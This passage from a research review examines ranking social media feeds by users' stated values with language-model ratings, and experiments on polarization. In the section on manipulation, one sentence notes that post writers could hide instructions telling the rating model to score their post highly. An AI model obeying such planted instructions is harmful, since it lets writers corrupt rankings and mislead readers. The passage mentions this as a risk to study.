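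Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The near-zero correlation alone cannot establish that, because sorting posts alphabetically would also produce one. It does mean that ranking by values changes the feed thoroughly. In the value-ranked feeds, posts about the welfare of others gained more prominence than posts about personal success, whereas pleasure and novelty had been the strongest values in X's own feeds.

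The slider settings matched people's questionnaire answers only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39. In a separate study, 13 people explained their choices aloud as they made them. One raised the achievement slider to get posts about AI research. Another cared about nature but lowered its slider because they expected people on X to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. Settings like these reflect people's guesses about what the platform will show, so an operator could not safely treat them as a record of what someone believes.

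### A larger library of values

Nineteen values may be too few to cover what people want to express. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension with 78 values drawn from six lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, one by Schwartz's predecessor Milton Rokeach and one compiled by Stray and colleagues. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each value as absent, weak or strong in a post. The extension then uses the same kind of weighted sum to rerank about 70 posts at a time, which takes five to ten seconds.

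The researchers removed 34 of the 145 values in the six lists because they were unsuited to scoring single posts. Some describe something larger than a post, such as "Control over your recommender", which describes the platform, and "Diversity of content", which describes a whole feed. Others, such as "Personal preferences", depend too heavily on the individual. The researchers then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, which reduced the remaining 111 to 78.

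This first cut limits the whole approach to values that can be judged from a single post. Privacy, users' control and fairness to little-known artists, like diversity, can't be judged that way, so teams that care about them still need list-based methods or changes to the product itself.

On a sample of 12 values, the model agreed with people about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time. In an experiment with 257 people, some received the full library and others received values from only one of the lists. People gave "Equality" an average weight of 0.50 with a single list but 0.07 with the full library, possibly because those with the full library used more specific values such as "Tolerance" and "Broadminded" instead. People with a single list gave 84 answers naming a value they missed, and 55 of these named one that the full library contains. Others asked for values the library lacks,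 such as wealth and queerness.

Kolluri and colleagues gain precision from the longer list, but they lose Schwartz's map of which values conflict. They also show new users five values first, which they acknowledge may influence what people select.

### Asking people what they want

Sliders require people to know what they want and find it on a list. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets people describe a feed in their own words, then has a language model interview them to fill in what they left out. The interview covers the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then the qualities that make a post welcome or unwelcome. In one case, a request for unbiased, well-sourced news became a detailed specification that favours posts with brief context and a link to the source, and penalises alarmist wording. One prompt based on the specification removes irrelevant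 posts, and another rates the rest.

The researchers tested this on posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. All 400 participants first wrote an ordinary description. Half then took the interview, while the other half wrote a second description with written guidance. Everyone compared the two resulting feeds without knowing which was which.

| Second method | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
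|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the feeds from their first descriptions. The improvement was modest, and more than a quarter of people preferred what they had written unaided. Some found the interview feed "extremely repetitive". Others had asked for so many qualities that few suitable posts existed, so the system filled the feed with poor matches. One person who wanted posts about Star Wars got fewer of them after the interview because the extra preferences had diluted the main one.

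An interview also happens only once, while people's interests change. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that prompts people to reflect while they watch YouTube Shorts. For example, if someone dislikes a video after watching several similar ones, the extension may suggest a preference to avoid such videos. A language model describes each upcoming video, and the software compares the description with the user's stated preferences. If too few suitable videos appear, the extension searches for some, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more like them. It can also insert or remove videos directly.

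In a ten-day trial with fifteen people, eight used Compass and seven used a version in which they had to open a settings page and start any later adjustment themselves.

| Average per person | Compass | Settings page only |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes made to existing preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |

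The last row is the most useful for designers of other systems. The seven people with the settings page made one refinement in total, and one person forgot that the system existed. Even very accurate value sliders would do little if users had to remember to use them.

Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because the sample was small. People who used Compass did not report a significantly better use of their time, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how well the system handled preferences to avoid something. Participants mostly named topics, such as the Beatles or restaurants in New York, and rarely mentioned the variety or pace of their feed or how compulsively they used it. The prompts appear beside a video, which probably leads people to think about its subject.

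### Recognition, preference and benefit

To measure success, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed, Popowski and colleagues whether they preferred it, and Barua and colleagues whether they felt their time was well spent. Each measure is closer to a benefit than the one before, and the results get weaker in the same order.

Users cannot steer a feed with sliders unless they can recognise the effect of their choices, but they can recognise that effect and still dislike the feed. Someone who turns up equality may correctly identify a feed full of reports of injustice and feel worse for reading it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues defend recognisability as the most direct test of whether the ranking preserves what users asked for, and accept that a single session cannot predict whether people would choose such a feed over a period of months.

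### Expressing a value without promoting it

Another problem is that a post can be rated sensibly and still not be what the user wanted. The CHI researchers' prompt includes an example post from a war zone about civilians who were shot while carrying white flags, which the researchers rated 6 for caring, the maximum. The rating makes sense because the writer clearly cares about the victims. But a user who asks for more caring may be hoping for kindness among neighbours, and the post may leave them angry or afraid instead of more caring.

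Researchers have asked raters at least three different questions. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) first asks how strongly a sentence expresses a value and tells raters that "Even if a sentence violates the value, it still expresses it." It then asks separately whether the sentence supports or violates the value. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues count only support, so a post that attacks tradition scores 0, the same as a post about the weather. Jia and colleagues ask whether a post would promote an attitude in its readers.

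The choice of method affects which posts a user sees. Suppose a user who is tired of arguments about tradition sets it to −1 under the second method. Posts that defend tradition would then rank below posts that attack it, which stay at zero, so the user would see only one side of the argument. Recording expression and support separately would let the user rank all posts about tradition lower.

Only the third question concerns effects on people, which a rater cannot see in the text. Jia and colleagues inferred these effects from signs such as name-calling, so they had good reason to test the finished feed on readers. They advise companies to run the same kind of test, using human ratings, before building an automated system.

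### Errors that favour some groups

Popular language models tend to reflect values common in Western countries, according to research that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite, so GPT-4o may overlook forms of respect or humility that are more familiar elsewhere when it rates posts. The team could not measure this bias because there are no objectively correct ratings for comparison. Agreement with the average American rater does not rule it out, since the raters may share the same bias. Both of the team's experiments also took place in the United States.

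Such a bias would affect writers as well as readers. If the model misinterprets a community's slang, that community's posts would rank lower in the feed, a problem shared with classifiers for harmful posts. Jia and colleagues warn that a model may also fail to recognise anti-democratic speech from a community whose language it handles poorly.

Writers can also manipulate the rankings. They might hide instructions in a post telling the model to rate it highly, a technique known as prompt injection. Less technical writers could add a few warm phrases about family and community to an advertisement. Small experiments are unlikely to reveal such manipulation, because nobody has yet had a reason to tailor posts to their rankings.

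### Who sets the weights

Jia and colleagues call their approach top-down because users did not choose the value used to rank their feeds. Many people would accept this when the aim is to discourage political violence, but the method works equally well for any value someone can define. A government could require platforms to set the weights for lawfulness and tradition to 1 and the weight for independent thoughts to −1 for every user. Platforms would not have to delete any posts, and users would have difficulty proving that their feeds had been changed.

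Jia's first experiment offers some evidence that this could work without people noticing. People who saw warnings over anti-democratic posts felt that the platform threatened free speech, while people whose feed ranked those posts last had no such concern. The researchers count this in favour of reranking. A probable reason for the difference is that people can see a warning but can't see that a post has been moved down. If so, their lack of concern is little evidence of whether they would have agreed to the reranking.

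Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention the danger of platforms or governments forcing values on people and promise to discuss safeguards, but their discussion deals mainly with the risk that users will isolate themselves. Values correlate with political views, so people who promote only their own may stop seeing anyone else's. The researchers suggest limiting how far each user can raise or lower a value, based on the range across the population. But someone would have to set that limit, and a platform that wanted to keep its users from muting a value could present the restriction as protection against filter bubbles.

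Even when users set the weights, whoever maintains the list still defines the values. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a "marketplace" where communities could add their own, but leave open whether a steering committee should approve each one or whether any value that follows a set of rules should be allowed. For now, the extension runs only in desktop browsers and can only reorder posts that X has already chosen to send.

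## Why do people's clicks and their stated values point to different rankings?

Someone who turns up the sliders for caring and tolerance may still spend the evening replying to posts that make them angry. Economists use the term revealed preferences for what people's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preferences for what they say they want. Ranking by one can produce a very different feed from ranking by the other, and researchers disagree about which is better evidence of a person's values.

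Early recommenders relied on what people said they liked. Netflix began with star ratings, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts, but few users would rate everything they watched or read, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. Economists also tend to trust behaviour more than statements, because statements may not predict what people do and people may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear.

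When and how a platform asks people also matters. A viewer can rate a video seconds after watching it, or say in advance what kind of feed they want. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) favours ratings of the current video because they capture the experience itself, whereas questions about interests or values capture longer-lasting attitudes. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* recommends asking in advance and in general terms, since people who rate posts while scrolling may show the same biases as when they click.

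### One user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. When a guest absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips, the host refills it, assuming that the guest wants more. But the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to assume that the guest wanted more.

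Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item hooks the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and allows for the time that the impulsive self will waste. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
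- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. This gives

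session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user stays away if the welfare from a visit would be negative. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five items. The table shows what happens as a platform makes its content more moreish.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
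| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | – | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A team that measured session length would see each change as an improvement until the user suddenly left. The team also could not tell this platform from a better one by session length alone. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to 0.9, people would view ten items and gain 20, whereas the nine-item session in the table is worth only 6.

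Moreish content is not always bad. If the average value of an item rose steadily from 3 to 4 as p went from 0 to 1, welfare would increase until p reached about 0.55 and then fall. Engagement can also mislead when no impulse is involved, for instance when someone has to watch a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered a short one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly ideal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

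The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so any harm it does comes from misreading their behaviour, not from a conflict between profit and their interests. But the model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that people correctly predict how much a visit will be worth, and someone who underestimated p might keep returning to sessions that leave them worse off.

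To help find out which kind of content it has, a platform could survey people about how much they want to view and compare their answers with how much they do view. Someone who wants to view five items but views nine has viewed four unwanted ones, which implies a p of 0.8. The platform should not simply minimise this gap, since people who never open the app have no gap.

### An experiment with actual and ideal preferences

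In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train an actual-preference model and an ideal-preference model, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. For 2,504 of these participants, the two models selected different articles. For example, the actual-preference model was more likely to select a story about a paternity scandal, and the ideal-preference model was more likely to select personal finance tips.

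| Result | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendation were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service. These answers concern a single article, though, and asking people whether it made them "better off" invites the same kind of reflection as asking what they would ideally read. A person might say they would reuse the service that recommends their ideal reading, but open the other one after a long day at work.

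The models inferred new participants' ideals from how inclined those people were to read each of 42 other articles now or save it for later, so the participants did not need to state their ideals. Some behaviour can therefore reveal considered preferences, if a system's designers know which behaviour to look for.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Earlier work led by Milli had instead inferred value from the "See less often" button.

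The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all) | +0.06 |
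| Wanting to see such tweets (political) | −0.18 |

Overall, Twitter's ranking was slightly better than the chronological feed at giving people what they said they wanted, but it was worse on politics. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety with Twitter's ranking, but also more happiness. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention.

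The researchers then simulated a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement timeline. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, so attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, it became much less common, and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not increase. That version combined what users asked for with a value the researchers had chosen.

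Milli and colleagues acknowledge that twenty tweets are a small pool, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if a platform could find more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

### How replies may mislead X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the ranking on X favours posts that express the values people hold. In September and October 2024, 715 American users reported their values on Schwartz's scale of 19 and let a browser extension collect their "Following" and "For You" feeds. A language model labelled the values in each post. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed, and compared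 them with the values each person had reported.

The table gives average rank correlations with people's stated values, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order).

| Compared with stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by X | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

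Across all participants, people's values correlated at 0.302 with posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.150 with X's amplification of those posts. X tended to promote posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and to demote those expressing caring and dependability. The negative correlation does not mean that the whole feed contradicts people's values, because the posts X was choosing among already matched them fairly well. In a replication, the correlation with amplification was slightly positive for Republicans (0.037) and again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.199).

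Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain part of the mismatch. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to argue. X's 2023 code weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so the system may count an angry reply as a sign of interest and show the person more posts to argue with.

The evidence for this loop is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement events, and the researchers had value labels for only 961 events from 149 people. If replies made up the same share of the labeled events, the finding rests on about 65 replies. The posts that attract the most engagement across X also fit Republicans' values better, which could produce part of the partisan difference regardless of what individual Democrats reply to. The researchers call for experiments to test the explanation.

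X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, partly confirmed it. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. X had since multiplied the predictor by 15 for friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The article gives no data for this. If he is right, X improved the feed without asking anyone about their values, by recognising that replies to friends usually mean something different from replies to strangers.

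### Young adults as designers

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked Americans aged 18 to 24 to build their own feed. In a preliminary survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone engaged with a low-quality source but gave that type of content at most one coin.

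This test is loose because ten coins spread over eight posts average 1.25 each, so a person who gave a post one coin had not clearly rejected it. The researchers interviewed only people with a gap, so their final sample of 20 cannot show how common such gaps are. It is more useful for learning how people reason about them.

Each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative), said what values should guide that user's feed, and ranked posts from a set of 15. They then compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by total engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, and five mentioned entertainment.

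The feeds that participants arranged for a fictional character also included about as many opposing political views as the engagement feed, unlike the stated-preference timeline that Milli's team had simulated. One participant put Fox News and CNN next to each other to avoid "one kind of content". This may be because people who judge tweets one at a time can reject each opposing view without noticing that none are left, while people who arrange a whole feed can see whether it is balanced. People may also choose a more balanced feed for a fictional character than for themselves.

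Four of the 20 people built feeds that resembled the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, including one who thought a company's goal was to keep people on the site. The other two wanted trustworthy feeds but did not know which sources were reliable. Kim and colleagues found that people can state a value clearly but lack the knowledge to apply it, a problem that ranking by their choices would not solve.

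### What platforms have learned from surveys

Platforms already combine what users say they value with data on their behaviour. In the 2024 workshop reported by Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms said they used surveys about individual items. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The predictions therefore account for only about 4% of the variation in answers, so they can improve the average feed while being wrong about many individual posts.

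Surveys can still have useful effects. In a 15-day test, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted survey answers about whether a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner to predict what people would dislike. This reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10% and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%.

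Survey results depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants found that people answered differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry, and that it was hard to get answers below four on a five-point scale. YouTube responded with options that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can exploit this by trying several innocuous questions until one supports a change they already want to make. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

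Few people answer surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few readers of POPROX, an experimental news recommender, completed its short weekly surveys, and that its researchers are considering whether to pay people to respond. Those who do answer may differ from those who don't. Meta tries to correct for this in its survey of Reels viewers by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but it still lists sampling bias as unfinished work. Such weighting can only correct for differences that a company has measured.

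A survey also has to provide information that a platform's records of behaviour don't. *Towards End-to-End Alignment* reports that satisfaction answers correlate strongly with behaviour, and treats this as evidence that the answers are valid. Bakhshi and colleagues see it as a strength of their question about returning that the answers overlap little with likes, comments and other engagement. Both arguments are reasonable, but they favour opposite results. Answers that closely follow behaviour are easy to predict and add little, while answers that diverge from it may contain new information or only noise. A team needs a further outcome to compare them with to tell which.

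### Long-term use as a tiebreaker

Companies usually choose retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. It has some appeal as a compromise because opening an app tends to be more deliberate than watching one more video. Cunningham (2023) notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that engagement ranking retains users better than a chronological feed.

Adding other signals may raise retention further. After YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Several platforms told the 2024 workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though the participants knew of no clear public evidence. Two accounts from Meta have since added some evidence. Meta says its Reels survey improved retention but gives no figure. The 0.03% gain in sessions that Bakhshi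 and colleagues found has a margin of error of 0.026 points, so the true effect may be close to zero. Their question helped most with people the platform knew little about. Among these users, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return the next day by 8.3 percentage points.

Some kinds of behaviour predict lasting use better than others. The workshop's participants thought that long comments, bookmarks and follows were more valuable than quick reactions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) supports this with data on people who moved from low to sustained higher use of a service where people save images, called Pins. Clicks on Pins were positively correlated with this change at first, but negatively correlated once the researchers accounted for how many Pins each person had seen. Saves and deeper engagement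 remained positively correlated with it. These are only correlations, so pushing people to save more Pins might not make them stay.

The two-selves model shows why retention cannot settle whether to rank by clicks or by stated values. In the earlier example, the user returns as long as a visit is worth more than nothing, whether its value is 10 or 1. High retention is therefore compatible with a feed that wastes most of a person's time. A fall in retention would be a clearer warning, but it comes only after users have left.

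### When should a platform overrule a click?

People who favour ranking by behaviour can argue that stated preferences describe the person someone would like to be. In Khambatta's experiment, people enjoyed the "ideal" articles less, and enjoyment is part of a good life too. A nurse who reads celebrity gossip after a night shift may say she ought to read about pensions, but that does not mean the gossip was a mistake. Preferences also change from day to day, as one of Kim's participants pointed out, so last month's considered answer may be a poor guide to what someone wants tonight.

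Another objection is that overriding people's behaviour is paternalistic. Khambatta and colleagues reply that most nudges require somebody to decide what is best for everyone, whereas a recommender can learn each person's own ideals. This is a good answer when people have stated those ideals and can change them. It is weaker when a model has only guessed them, as in the experiment, because users may never learn that the system is ranking by its guess at their ideals instead of by what they want to click.

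However, when an impulse and a considered wish conflict, ranking by engagement usually favours the impulse, and few users correct it. Most platforms told the workshop that no more than a few percent of their users adjust ranking controls. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure reliably measures how many people want to see like counts.

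A platform can use clicks and stated values for different decisions. Clicks are a reasonable guide to which of two football reports a fan will prefer, and asking each time would be a nuisance. They are a worse guide to how much football, outrage or late-night viewing the fan wants overall, but the platform can ask about that occasionally and let the fan revise the answer. Bernstein, the senior author of the X study, told Stanford HAI that values should inform platforms as much as engagement does, but also that feeds should not "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with". Using stated values would not guarantee that, since the timeline that Milli's team simulated from people's stated preferences contained fewer tweets from the other political side than Twitter's own ranking did.

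## Do value-based rankings change anything beyond the feed?

Milli's team simulated a timeline that contained less hostility, but nobody used it as their ordinary feed, so the study could not show whether it would change how people feel about their political opponents. Testing that requires changing the feeds people actually use and then surveying them. Most such experiments measure affective polarization, usually with a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

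### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) applied the societal objective function that Jia and colleagues had tried on fixed feeds to live ones. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed on X, and a language model checked the political posts for the same eight anti-democratic attitudes. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them.

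The 1,256 people who finished the study, in the summer of 2024, saw posts in X's own order for three days. For the next seven days, the software moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added hostile posts from other participants' feeds to some other people's feeds. Jia explains in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that the team removed no posts because doing so might raise concerns about censorship. The team's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports these results, each compared with a control group.

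| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per person per day | 85.4 down | 10.9 up |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
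| Sadness, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The shift of about two degrees is less than half the five-degree shift that Jia and colleagues found, probably because the feeds in their study contained only political posts. On X, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average participant's feed before the changes. Even these participants were an unusually political group, because the researchers excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political.

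The two halves of the experiment had similar effects, although the software moved 85 hostile posts a day down in one and only 11 up in the other. If every hostile post did the same damage, moving posts down should have had a much larger effect. Perhaps the first few posts do most of the harm, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell. The 95% confidence interval was 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling.

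Most participants (74.2%) noticed no change in their experience of X, so few could have been tailoring their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. By the final survey, the day after the experiment ended, the changes in anger and sadness had disappeared. The change in warmth remained, but nobody knows how long it lasted after that.

In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. A company that cares about engagement would want a larger test before relying on either result.

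### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a bigger and longer experiment. They invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might improve relations between groups, and chose three with help from a panel of judges. They added two of their own, built on experimental classifiers from Jigsaw's Perspective service. Jigsaw helped fund the work. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension altered the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, X and Reddit. Each person received one of the five rankers or, in the control group, the platform's own order.

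"Uprank Bridging" sorted posts and comments by the average of six scores, for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also subtracted penalties:

score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of the six scores. P covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a cluster of outrage, scapegoating and alienation. T covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Suppose a well-argued but furious post has a B of 0.6, a P of 0.5 and a T of 0.3, and a mild personal story has a B of 0.4 and a P and T of zero. Uprank Bridging ranks the furious post first, 0.6 to 0.4. The penalties for P and T lower the furious post's score to 0.2, so the story, still at 0.4, ranks first.

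"Diverse Approval" is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours items that appeal to groups who usually disagree. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, applies the same idea. In the experiment, the ranker replaced posts about political or social issues with others that both parties' supporters might like. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post on a scale from 1 to 5, and the lower estimate became the post's score. A post with estimates of 5 and 1 therefore scores lower than one with two 3s, although both average 3. Only posts scoring at least 3 qualified.

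"Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that GPT-4o had selected mainly for contradicting partisan stereotypes. The example in its prompt was Texas producing more solar energy than California. The designers theorized that people dislike their political opponents partly because they think those opponents are more extreme and more alike than they are.

"Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets without removing any posts. It chose posts that resembled what the person already saw and added up to 15% of a day's posts. Left-leaning outlets got a quarter of the weight, moderate ones half and right-leaning ones a quarter.

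The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
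| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The polarization index combines the feeling thermometer with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. The average would change by the same amount if three in twenty people narrowed their gap by ten degrees and nobody else changed. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so the result is just short of statistical significance.

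Stray and colleagues compare this 1.5 with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi's team found, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.1 is a change in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, which narrowed partly because they cooled towards their own side. That counts as less polarization by the usual definition, but not everyone who wants friendlier politics would call it a success.

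Both teams also compare their effects with the rise of polarization in the United States. Stray's team puts that rise at 0.6 degrees a year, so an effect of 1.5 degrees equals about two and a half years of increase. But the national rise has lasted for decades, and nobody has checked whether the experimental effects last after people stop using the extension. Other methods of reducing polarization produce larger shifts, 5.4 degrees on average in a meta-analysis that Stray and colleagues cite, but most of those were single sessions, whereas a ranking change can run indefinitely and reach everyone on a platform.

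Averaged over all five rankers, the experiment had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Reported experience got slightly worse, as measured by an index of whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected badly or seen something "bad for the world". The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the decline, and Stray and colleagues suggest that people find bad news and challenges to their beliefs unpleasant. Add News had the worst effect on experience, but also the largest effect on polarization.

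The time figures in the bottom row probably do not cover all five rankers, because they match, to within a thousandth of a minute, those the paper reports for the two Perspective rankers alone. A simple average of the five separate results for X is a gain of about 0.13 minutes a day, not the 0.32 shown. Two of the rankers significantly raised time on X, from an average of about three minutes, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. But Diverse Approval lowered it by half a minute.

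### How far to trust the pooled result

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week and entered the sample. The rankers cannot have caused these early departures, because everyone kept the platform's own order for at least 14 days. Later dropout could bias the results more. Only 53% of the sample answered a follow-up survey, and the last one, in January 2025, drew 3,739 responses. Response rates were almost equal in the treated and control groups, which makes a serious bias less likely. The results could still be biased if, for instance, the new rankings drove away angry people while the control group lost bored ones.

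The sample was also unusual because the team screened more than 250,000 people and accepted only those who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. The extension could not change what they saw on their phones. On average, it recorded about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined. Piccardi's participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, though the two teams measured time differently. Such limited exposure probably reduced the effect.

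The experiment lasted six months, but the 0.027 effect combines answers from January with answers from the week before the November election, so it is not purely a six-month effect. On Facebook, the three rankers that insert posts started only on 21 October, about a week before the earlier survey opened. Stray and colleagues suspect they measured a lasting effect, since users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, although the 2022 synthesis, also led by Stray, allowed for up to six months.

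Chance is another possible explanation. The team had registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If no ranker had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one outcome reaching significance. The polarization result has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. The estimated effects of all five rankers were in the same direction, but the researchers compared them all with one control group. If that group happened to become more polarized than average, every ranker would look better than it was.

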